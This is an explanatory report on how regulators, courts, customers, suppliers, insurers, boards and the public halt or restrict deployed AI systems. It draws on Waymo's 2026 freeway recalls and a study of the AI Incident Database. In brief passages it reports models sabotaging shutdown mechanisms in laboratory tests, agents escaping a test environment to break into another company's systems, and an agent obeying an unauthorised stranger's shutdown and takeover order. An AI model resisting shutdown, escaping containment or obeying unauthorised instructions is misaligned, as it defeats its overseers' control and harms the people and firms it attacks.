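# Who can stop an AI system: how customers, regulators, insurers, boards and the public halt or limit AI in use

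## What it means to halt or limit an AI system, and who can do it

Regulators, courts, customers, suppliers, insurers, company boards and the public can each stop an AI system or limit what it does, some by giving an order and others by withdrawing something the system needs. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, suspended freeway rides nationwide after California called its cars an "imminent hazard". The cars kept running on local streets, according to International Business Times' *Waymo Suspends Freeway Rides Nationwide* (2026).

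An AI system is a deployed product or service that uses AI, such as a driverless taxi, a customer-service assistant or software that ranks job applicants. It is distinct from the trained model inside it, and one model may be used in thousands of systems. The provider is the organisation that builds and supplies the system or the model. The operator, which European Union law calls the deployer, runs the system in its own work. Waymo is both the provider and the operator of its taxis. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is only its operator, so if the tool starts making mistakes, the hospital can switch it off only in its own wards.

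A system's scope is what it may do: which tasks, where, for whom, how much, and with how much human approval. To halt a system is to end its operation, temporarily or permanently. To restrict it is to reduce its scope while it keeps running. Waymo's freeway suspension was a restriction, though for a passenger who needed the freeway it may have had the same effect as a halt. A veto is the power to halt or restrict a system without the operator's agreement. In politics, a veto suggests a refusal in advance, as when a president declines to sign a bill, but a veto over an AI system in use applies to something that is already operating and that people may rely on.

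### Orders and withdrawals

A veto can be a formal power, as when a regulator, minister or judge has legal authority to order a stop. An operator that ignores the order risks fines or the loss of its permit. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The government cited a risk of "jailbreaking", or getting round the models' safeguards, but Anthropic considered the risk minimal (Crosman 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*).

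A veto can also consist of withdrawal. An AI system needs things that other people provide, among them customers, insurance cover, cloud computing, money and a certain amount of public consent. Whoever provides one of these can take it away without having any legal authority over the system. (A permit belongs under both headings, since a regulator that suspends one uses a formal power to remove something the system needs.)

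The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic is a case of a customer withdrawing. The dispute began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused Pentagon head Pete Hegseth's demand that it lift its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In September a US court declined to overturn the ban (Digital Journal, *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic*, 2026). Both sides used a veto, Anthropic as supplier by limiting what Claude could do, and the Pentagon as customer by taking its business elsewhere.

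Formal orders and customer withdrawal differ most in the reasons they require. A formal order normally needs a basis in law, and the operator can contest it in court. A customer who leaves has to explain only what the contract requires. Withdrawal is therefore quick and hard to appeal, but it protects people unevenly, because customers withdraw for their own reasons. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) places market pressure and ethics first among three lines of defence against AI risks, ahead of existing law and new law. It argues that they work where the interests of developers and customers coincide, and less well where they do not. Buyers avoid a system with poor security because it would harm them, but an employer has less reason to drop applicant-ranking software that wrongly rejects good candidates, because the employer never meets them.

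Some stops are neither a formal order nor a voluntary withdrawal. Late in 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked X, the social network, to stop training its models on personal data collected by Grok Bot, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human supervision). X complied, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, and the commissioner, Dale Sunderland, made clear that the operation of agents was not in itself the problem. The restriction therefore applied only to one use of the data, and the agent could keep running. On its face this was only a request, but a request carries more weight when the body making it could follow up with an order, so it would be a mistake to count such cases as voluntary.

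### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice, rather than the engineering problem that terms like "kill switch" and "stop button" suggest. For any stop, Perez asks what can technically be interrupted, how quickly and with what damage; who may order the interruption; what evidence justifies it; and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence is good enough.

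An escalator is a simple case. Its red button halts the steps at once, usually safely. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reproduces a statement from the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs Boston's public transport, saying that anyone may press the button. The danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise.

A stop button can still fail if nobody presses it. Around five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, outside Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery. More than a dozen people passed him over the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two briefly tried to help, but none of them pressed the button, and the escalator ran until an employee stopped it at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's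 *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* puts the first emergency call at roughly 18 minutes after the fall, so at least one passer-by understood that something was badly wrong and called for help.

All four questions had good answers that morning, but nobody thought of the button. Publicity may help. The authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the death, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in late July, the person in front hit the emergency stop, as WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026) describes. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked. Publicity also carries a risk, since an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided advertising its buttons for fear of pranksters, Perez notes, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

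It can be harder to work out how to stop other machines and who should decide. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the release the operator feared, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so trained staff have to shut it down in a fixed order. The person who notices the danger may have no authority to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. Staff can also misread the warnings they get. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but staff blamed the high pressure on a familiar build-up of condensate, and a gas release killed four workers. On a modern British train, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether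 to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

Anthropic's June withdrawal shows how the questions apply to AI. The company could cut off access to its models. The dispute was over whether the government or the company should have the authority to do so, whether a bypass that Anthropic called narrow and already known was reason enough, and who should have the final say on the models' safety.

AI agents are harder to halt or limit than other AI systems. The developer, the operator and the company that owns the computers can each stop only part of an agent's system. The firm under suspicion usually judges the evidence against itself. A capable agent may also resist being stopped. In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, though Perez notes that such tests show the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. The opposite failure, in which an agent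 obeys a shutdown order from someone with no authority to give it, has occurred outside the laboratory. In one case Perez cites, a stranger took on the owner's display name and told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over administrative control, and the agent did all three.

A built-in switch is not enough to stop an AI system, because someone must also have the right to use it, grounds for using it and the presence of mind to act. Among the recorded AI incidents that Perez studied, built-in cut-offs accounted for the fewest stops. A single switch also does not reach every part of an agent, whose model, software and tools may run on several companies' machines, so halting one part can leave the others running.

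### Who holds a veto

The table compares the seven groups that can halt or restrict a system in use. The speeds are rough, typical figures, and a determined regulator or a frightened board can act faster.

| Who | What they control | Usual instrument | How fast it acts | How widely the stop reaches | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Permits and access to the market | Suspension, order to withdraw, recall (for software, often just an update) | Hours or days in an emergency, otherwise months | Every system the order covers in their territory, sometimes further | The regulator, a court, the legislature |
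| Courts | The legal right to carry on | Injunction, order to delete, or cancellation of another body's stop | Days for an interim order, years for a final judgment | Mainly the parties to the case | The same court or a higher one |
| Customers | Their own use and the revenue it brings | Ending a contract or letting it lapse | At once for their own use, though payments may run on | Their own organisation, and contractors if the buyer is large enough to insist | The customer |
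| Suppliers | Models, cloud computing, data, app stores, payments | Closing an account or cutting off access | Minutes to days | Every system that depends on the supply, until its operator finds another | The supplier, now and then a court |
| Insurers | Cover for losses | Exclusion, condition, refusal to renew | Usually at renewal, often once a year | Policyholders whose contracts carry the clause | The insurer, or a rival that offers cover |
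| Boards | The company's own decisions | Instruction to managers to pause or withdraw | Hours if members meet specially, otherwise the next meeting | Everything the company itself runs or supplies | The board, or shareholders who replace it |
| The public | Custom, votes and goodwill | Boycott, ballot, lawsuit, pressure on officials | Days to years | Anything from one town to a whole market | The same public, or a higher level of government |

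Regulators can move quickly once harm is visible. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the American one on 13 March, within days of the plane's second crash and before investigators had established a cause. Regulators are weaker before anything has gone publicly wrong. Perez finds that agencies and courts mostly act after the event, and handle large, concentrated harms better than small ones spread over many people.

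The scope of a stop often differs from the scope of the authority behind it. California has no authority over freeways in other states, yet Waymo's suspension was national. The Commerce Department's order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. In both cases, the number of people affected depended on how the company chose to comply, or on its technical inability to comply more narrowly.

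An organisation that deploys an AI system can usually stop only its own use of it. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system (one the Act singles out for stricter rules) endangers people must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez points out that the deployer has no say in whether the system keeps running for anyone else. A supplier's decision reaches much further and can affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

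Reversal is also more complicated than a table column suggests. In 2010 a US court blocked the government's six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and the government replaced it with another to the same effect. Private cut-offs can stay in doubt for just as long as public ones. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that automatically collected data from LinkedIn pages, and the two litigated for more than five years before LinkedIn won through its contract terms and a settlement.

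Insurers cannot switch off an AI system. They can write an exclusion, a clause that denies payment for a named kind of loss, but the operator can still continue at its own risk. An exclusion works as a veto only where a law, a lender or a customer requires cover, or where the possible loss is too large for the operator to bear.

Boards fit the definition awkwardly for a different reason, because a board belongs to the company that runs or supplies the system. Its veto overrides the company's own managers, who may have good reason to keep a profitable product going. Boards have little formal support for using that veto. The voluntary accord that the US president and executives of six AI companies signed in September 2026 recommends a board committee as one of four layers of control, but Perez finds no provision in the accord for halting a running system.

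The public seldom stops an AI system directly and instead acts through the other groups. Voters press the officials who issue permits, injured people go to court, and customers who leave in large enough numbers give a board a reason to reconsider the system.

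## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

Nobody keeps a general register of halted AI systems, so any estimate of how often these groups stop one has to come from records made for other purposes. The most thorough estimate is Perez's, which draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors collect reports of harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez looked at what had stopped the system in each incident and found that in four out of five, nothing had.

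### How the incident study worked

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, the oldest from 2003 and at least half from 2024 or later. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and excluded them from the results. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately coded the other 1,400. Each used the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it.

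Perez set the questions before the models began coding the incidents. The models classified AI as either central or incidental to the harm, and dropping the incidental cases left 1,213 incidents. For each of these, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and assessed whether stopping it would have been feasible. Where no means of stopping it existed, they also recorded whether a technology or a legal power was missing.

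The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only about 60%. Perez settled some disagreements personally and others by written rules. Where no rule applied, disagreements were resolved against the article's thesis, so a disputed stop counted as a stop. Perez wrote these rules after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but registered them publicly before applying them to the whole set.

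These disagreements do not change the finding that most incidents involved no stop. The share is 80%, or about 86% if the disputed cases are decided the other way, and it is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Both models can still make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

### Who stopped the systems

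Of the 1,213 incidents, 241 involved a stop. Private organisations made 76 of the stops, more than any other group, usually by withdrawing or suspending their own product. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. Agencies and governments ordered 58, including California's 2021 suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX.

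Courts ordered 41 stops. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law, and 13 on private claims, such as those over contracts or injuries. Platforms and infrastructure firms, such as cloud providers, cut off another 34 systems. The remaining 32 stops, about one in eight of the total, came from cut-offs built into the systems themselves.

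These categories cover only some of the groups that can stop an AI system. Insurers and departing customers have no categories of their own, so the study cannot show how often either group stops a system. If a customer dropped a faulty product, the incident would probably still count as one in which the system was not stopped. The study also cannot show how often boards stop systems, because a board's order and a product manager's decision both count as private decisions.

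The 80% figure also depends on a strict definition of a stop. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, who was scraped and slightly bruised, and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident is coded as having no stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, does count as a stop. The two cases seem much alike, since both operators took their machines out of service after an accident. Counting every later withdrawal would raise the share of stops above 20%, by an amount that depends on how many of the 972 incidents ended as the mall's did.

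Some of the 972 systems kept running, but in other cases the harm had ended before anyone could stop it, so the 80% is not the share of harmful systems still running.

### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

In all 1,213 incidents, it would have been possible in principle to stop the system. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it, as with the button at Davis station. In the other 632, nobody had set one up. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology.

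COMPAS, which scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, illustrates a legal gap. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed its use in sentencing, with cautions, and no other body had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. A 2016 Tesla crash illustrates a technical gap. The car, on Autopilot, failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky and drove under the lorry, killing the driver. No regulator's order could have stopped the car in time, and the technology that might have done so did not yet exist.

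It is not always clear whether a stop was unused or absent. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder may record the stop as available but unused, and another may record it as absent because nobody could compel the operator to use it. The two models disagree in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez's default counted such cases as unused stops, so this ambiguity can only make the figure of 632 too low.

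The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable, because much of it results from one coding rule. When AI-generated content, such as a deepfake, caused harm by spreading through platforms, coders were told to record a legal gap. Perez's reason is that victims mainly lack a remedy that works across borders and a rule requiring someone to remove the content. But no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand either, so a reader could fairly call many of these gaps technical.

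Claude cited the convention in 331 of the 506 legal gaps and Codex in 322. Both cited it in 249. Recoding only those 249 as technical would leave 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones, reversing the headline result. Perez's own test changes only the 78 cases that a tie-breaking rule had settled, which lowers the legal share from 80% to no less than 68%.

### Physical harm and agents

The balance between legal and technical gaps also varies with the kind of harm and the kind of system, as the table shows for the 632 incidents in which the system could have been stopped but was not.

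| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The deepfake convention explains part of this contrast, since most of the harms it covers are informational, economic or societal. It does not explain why technical gaps are so common in cases of physical harm. Vehicles account for 15 of those 51 gaps and robots for nine. Another 18 involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, where the system took no physical action.

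The database contains 120 incidents involving agents, a category that includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and about 38 of them ended in a stop. Perez concludes that agents usually go unstopped because the technical capacity to stop them is missing. That holds for the 35 agent incidents in the table, but in about 47 others someone had a usable stop and did not use it. Some of those 47 will be doubtful cases placed there by default, but failure to act looks at least as common as missing technology.

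Agents are the systems most likely to be halted. Systems were stopped in 18% of incidents involving systems that are not agents, 23% of those involving systems that assist a human decision, and 32% of those involving agents. The pattern holds after allowing for the type of harm, but it depends on the labels for autonomy, which were among the least reliable in the study. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may be more dangerous, but the data are not enough to tell which. Permits may also matter, because many of the agents in the database are vehicles, and a regulator can stop a licensed driverless car by suspending its permit. If permits explain the higher rate, the 32% figure is a poor guide to how often software agents are stopped, since most of them run without a permit.

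The data include only two cases of systems that resisted a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unprompted political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case is much like the shutdown sabotage seen in laboratory tests. The data end in May 2026, two months before some 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped that intrusion before anyone knew where it came from.

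### Stops that the incident database misses

The database contains only incidents that somebody reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the under-reporting of AI harms as systemic. A stop that quietly prevented harm is especially unlikely to make the news. The database also often lacks any record of what the companies did afterwards. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found a public response from an allegedly responsible organisation for only 48 incidents.

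Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a second catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, in October 2025. Among its 2,109 entries they found 91 AI systems that organisations had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. That is under 5% of entries, compared with the 20% of incidents in which Perez found a stop. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Chappidi and Singh left out systems that later came back, including Uber's cars, which returned to the road in Pittsburgh. They also relied on the repository's notes on how each organisation responded, so they would have missed any withdrawal not recorded there.

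*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two catalogues and found 20 in the AIAAIC Repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. Neither catalogue is close to complete, at least for agents.

Recall rates can be calculated for AI medical devices because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of those it has authorised, whether or not they have caused harm. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled by August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Recalls were about three times as common among devices with no clinical performance study as among those with one (7.8% against 2.6%).

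Two other counts are similar. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, of which about 43% came within a year of authorisation, according to Healthcare Dive. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of devices were recalled and that software faults caused three-quarters of the recalls. All three figures overstate how often devices left use, because a recall may be only a software update. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied had no matching report in either of the safety databases they searched, so a count based on reported problems would have missed about half of them.

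The US government keeps an inventory of its own AI uses, including those it has retired. It listed about 3,600 uses for 2025, roughly 9% of them retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The retired uses can include projects dropped before deployment, because the White House budget office (OMB) applies the label to any listed use whose development or operation an agency has discontinued, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

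US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their "high-impact" AI uses up to minimum safety standards or end them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that few uses were stopped. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and kept 90 running. The State Department retired one. The Energy Department relabelled two uses as no longer high-impact and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one, which freed all three from the standards.

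Company surveys suggest that stops are far more common than any of these records show. Sinch (2026) reports that 74% of organisations with a live AI agent for customer communications have had to shut one down or roll it back. According to Customer Experience Dive, the survey covered more than 2,500 senior decision-makers in ten countries, and the share rose to 81% among organisations with mature governance. This may be because better oversight catches more faults. The 74% counts companies rather than systems, so it includes a firm that withdrew one agent out of twenty. Sinch sells communications services to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

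Organisations also limit AI because of cost. In June 2026 nearly half of the 2,145 senior leaders KPMG surveyed said their organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused AI agents when running costs exceeded the value they produced (PPC Land, 2026). Some of those agents had presumably never gone into service. Cost rarely appears in the incident catalogues, where Chappidi and Singh found resource constraints behind only four of their 91 abandoned systems. Even there, the public explanation can differ from the complaint. After critics accused Stanford's language model Alpaca of spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it.

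## Regulators of driverless vehicles: permits, restrictions and recalls

Restrictions and recalls of driverless cars are better documented publicly than the company withdrawals those surveys count, because a regulator has to give a reason for restricting a car and a manufacturer has to file papers to recall one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the most experience restricting driverless cars. Its dealings with Waymo in 2026 cover most of the procedure, from the permit to the company's attempt to regain access to roads it had lost.

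### Who regulates a driverless taxi

Three public bodies regulate driverless vehicles in California. The DMV decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and which roads it may use. It issues separate permits for testing with a human driver on board, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means service to the public. In June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver and six could test without one, according to a California State Assembly committee paper.

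The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the taxi business rather than the car, setting the terms on which a company may charge passengers for driverless rides. It describes those terms as building on the DMV's rules and permits (CPUC, 2026), so a paid ride needs approval from both agencies. If the DMV closes a road to driverless cars, paid trips there end without an order from the CPUC.

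A company may also need both the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to let its vehicles back on the road. On 3 December 2026 the CPUC's commissioners voted 5–0 to simplify reinstatement when the CPUC had suspended a permit only because the DMV acted first. The DMV's reinstatement can now be enough to restore the CPUC permit, unless the case raises a separate passenger-safety question for the CPUC. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox had asked for the DMV's decision to settle the matter, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

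The third body, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), deals with defects in vehicles and their equipment nationwide. Its main tool is the recall. It does not issue permits for robotaxi services, so it cannot suspend them. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and then fix it free of charge. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to carry one out, though most manufacturers agree before it does so.

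Waymo's robotaxi recalls are unusual because the company owns every car it recalls, so it has no customers to notify or dealers to supply. It repairs its own fleet, often with a software update, and reports what it did to the government.

### From permit to order

A company that wants to deploy driverless cars has to describe the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are meant to drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the version that the DMV last approved, on 21 November 2025. It specifies the types of road and maps the areas. Only the areas had changed since the DMV approved the description in March 2025, so Waymo could ask for new territory without reopening the rest of the description.

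Regulators need to know about problems once driverless cars are on the road. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. But a car that drives into a closed lane and out again without hitting anything may never appear in those reports.

The rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, and announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), partly fill that gap. Since 1 July, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also send a manufacturer its own demands in a "Preliminary Information Notice".

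If the reports together indicate a danger, the DMV can issue an order. The April rules let it restrict just part of a company's operations. Repeated or severe violations can bring what the DMV calls "incremental enforcement actions", up to suspending or revoking the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. In August 2023, after a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation instead of ordering it to, and Cruise agreed.

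The order then stays in place until the company shows what it has corrected and the DMV, after reviewing the evidence, decides to lift it.

### Waymo's voluntary pause and the June recall

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. In the company's filings, the construction-zone problems that led to the 2026 recalls first appear in Arizona. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway works. The company's Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

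On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said its software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and dealt with the root causes. The DMV had not ordered the restriction.

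The recall took longer. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company reported it to NHTSA on 12 June. The recall covered all 3,871 cars in the fleet that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, because they all ran the faulty software.

NHTSA's letter acknowledging Waymo's recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), records that Waymo was still developing the remedy and had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. The agency asked for eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, but did not require Waymo to get its approval before returning to freeways.

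Waymo started updating the software on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo reported in an amended filing of 2 July that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

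Press reports put the return to freeways later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described it as just beginning on 29 July. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers, though the filing does not make that distinction. Whichever date is right, Waymo both imposed the restriction and judged that its own fix was good enough to lift it.

### The November order

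The problem recurred after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's second freeway recall, filed on 19 November, lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, driving ahead of traffic to slow it down. The Waymo moved onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it. Video spread widely. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

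Waymo changed its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed freeway lanes less often. On 9 November three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The DMV issued its order two days later.

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. He also pointed to the "similar incidents" of 18 May, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. None of the November freeway incidents had caused a collision or an injury, so the DMV's case rested on recurrence. The same error five months after a recall suggested that Waymo had not understood its cause, whereas a single incident might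 have been a fluke.

The order amended Waymo's permits. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a freeway restriction added to the deployment permit, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV also restricted the driverless testing permit. Without the second restriction, Waymo could have kept sending empty cars onto the same freeways as tests. Waymo could still drive with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and Potter reports that it was doing so on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions testing with a specialist only outside California.

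The restriction applied from 11 November but became public only on 17 November. By then Waymo had also taken its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said only that it wanted to evaluate its performance. The April incidents in Phoenix suggest a practical reason for the wider pause, since a fault that appears in both Arizona and California is unlikely to be specific to Californian roads.

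Waymo's national pause on freeway driving then became part of a federal recall in November. The recall covered 4,488 cars, including those with the newer sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. Waymo had no finished remedy, so it listed the removal of freeway driving as its interim measure. Putting driverless cars back on freeways in Phoenix without a fix would now contradict its own filing with NHTSA.

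The DMV will lift its order when Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions to address the deficiencies that precipitated the restrictions". In practice, Waymo must show that its cars can cope with construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy on 30 November, so the order still stood. The DMV has not published a number of clean miles or a test that would satisfy it, and it is hard to say how much clean driving would prove a fix.

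The two pauses of 2026 differ mainly in who can end them. In June Waymo could return to the freeways without anyone's permission, but since November it has had to persuade the DMV first, at least in California. Waymo's committee acted within a day of the May incidents, faster than the DMV, which took six days after the Burlingame incursion. Three more cars entered closed lanes during those six days. But Waymo had kept its cars on the freeways that autumn despite several incidents before Burlingame. It does not explain in its filings why it paused after incidents with seven cars in one day but not after eight incidents over five weeks.

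### Three other ways to restrict a car

Regulators have also used a full suspension, a recall by software update and a freeze on new permits. These measures differ in how much they stop.

| Case | What it stopped | What it left running | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, November 2026: permit restriction | Driverless cars on California freeways, in service or in testing | Driverless rides on other roads | The DMV |
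| Cruise, October 2023: permit suspension | All of Cruise's driverless driving in California | Testing with a human driver | The DMV, and the CPUC for passenger service |
| Tesla, December 2023: recall by software update | Some ways of misusing Autopilot | About two million cars, with Autopilot still available | Nobody needs to, since the cars never stopped |
| China, 2026: freeze on new permits | New permits for driverless cars | Cars that already had permits | The authorities that issue the permits |

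On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect.

A narrower order that only took Cruise off particular roads would not have removed the danger, because a car can move off with someone underneath it on any street, at any hour. The DMV had also lost confidence in the company. It accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and said that at their first meeting Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably made it hard for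 some officials to see, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud.

The weak point of a permit system is that the operator holds much of the evidence the regulator needs. The DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise, and the company's cars kept driving in the city during that time. Losing a regulator's trust can also have permanent consequences. Cruise never recovered the two permits, and General Motors ended its robotaxi business in December 2024.

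Tesla's Autopilot had no operating permit for regulators to suspend, so it was limited through a recall. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers the car and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to stay alert. In December 2023, after NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot for more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The agency thought that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but it sent out an update that added warnings and could lock drivers out of Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them.

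No Tesla had to leave the road, and drivers could keep using Autopilot before and after the update. There is a good case for this approach, since two million private owners needed their cars, most were not misusing the system, and a download reached them far faster than a repair shop could have. The risk is that if the update fails, the cars stay on the road with Autopilot still available. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed.

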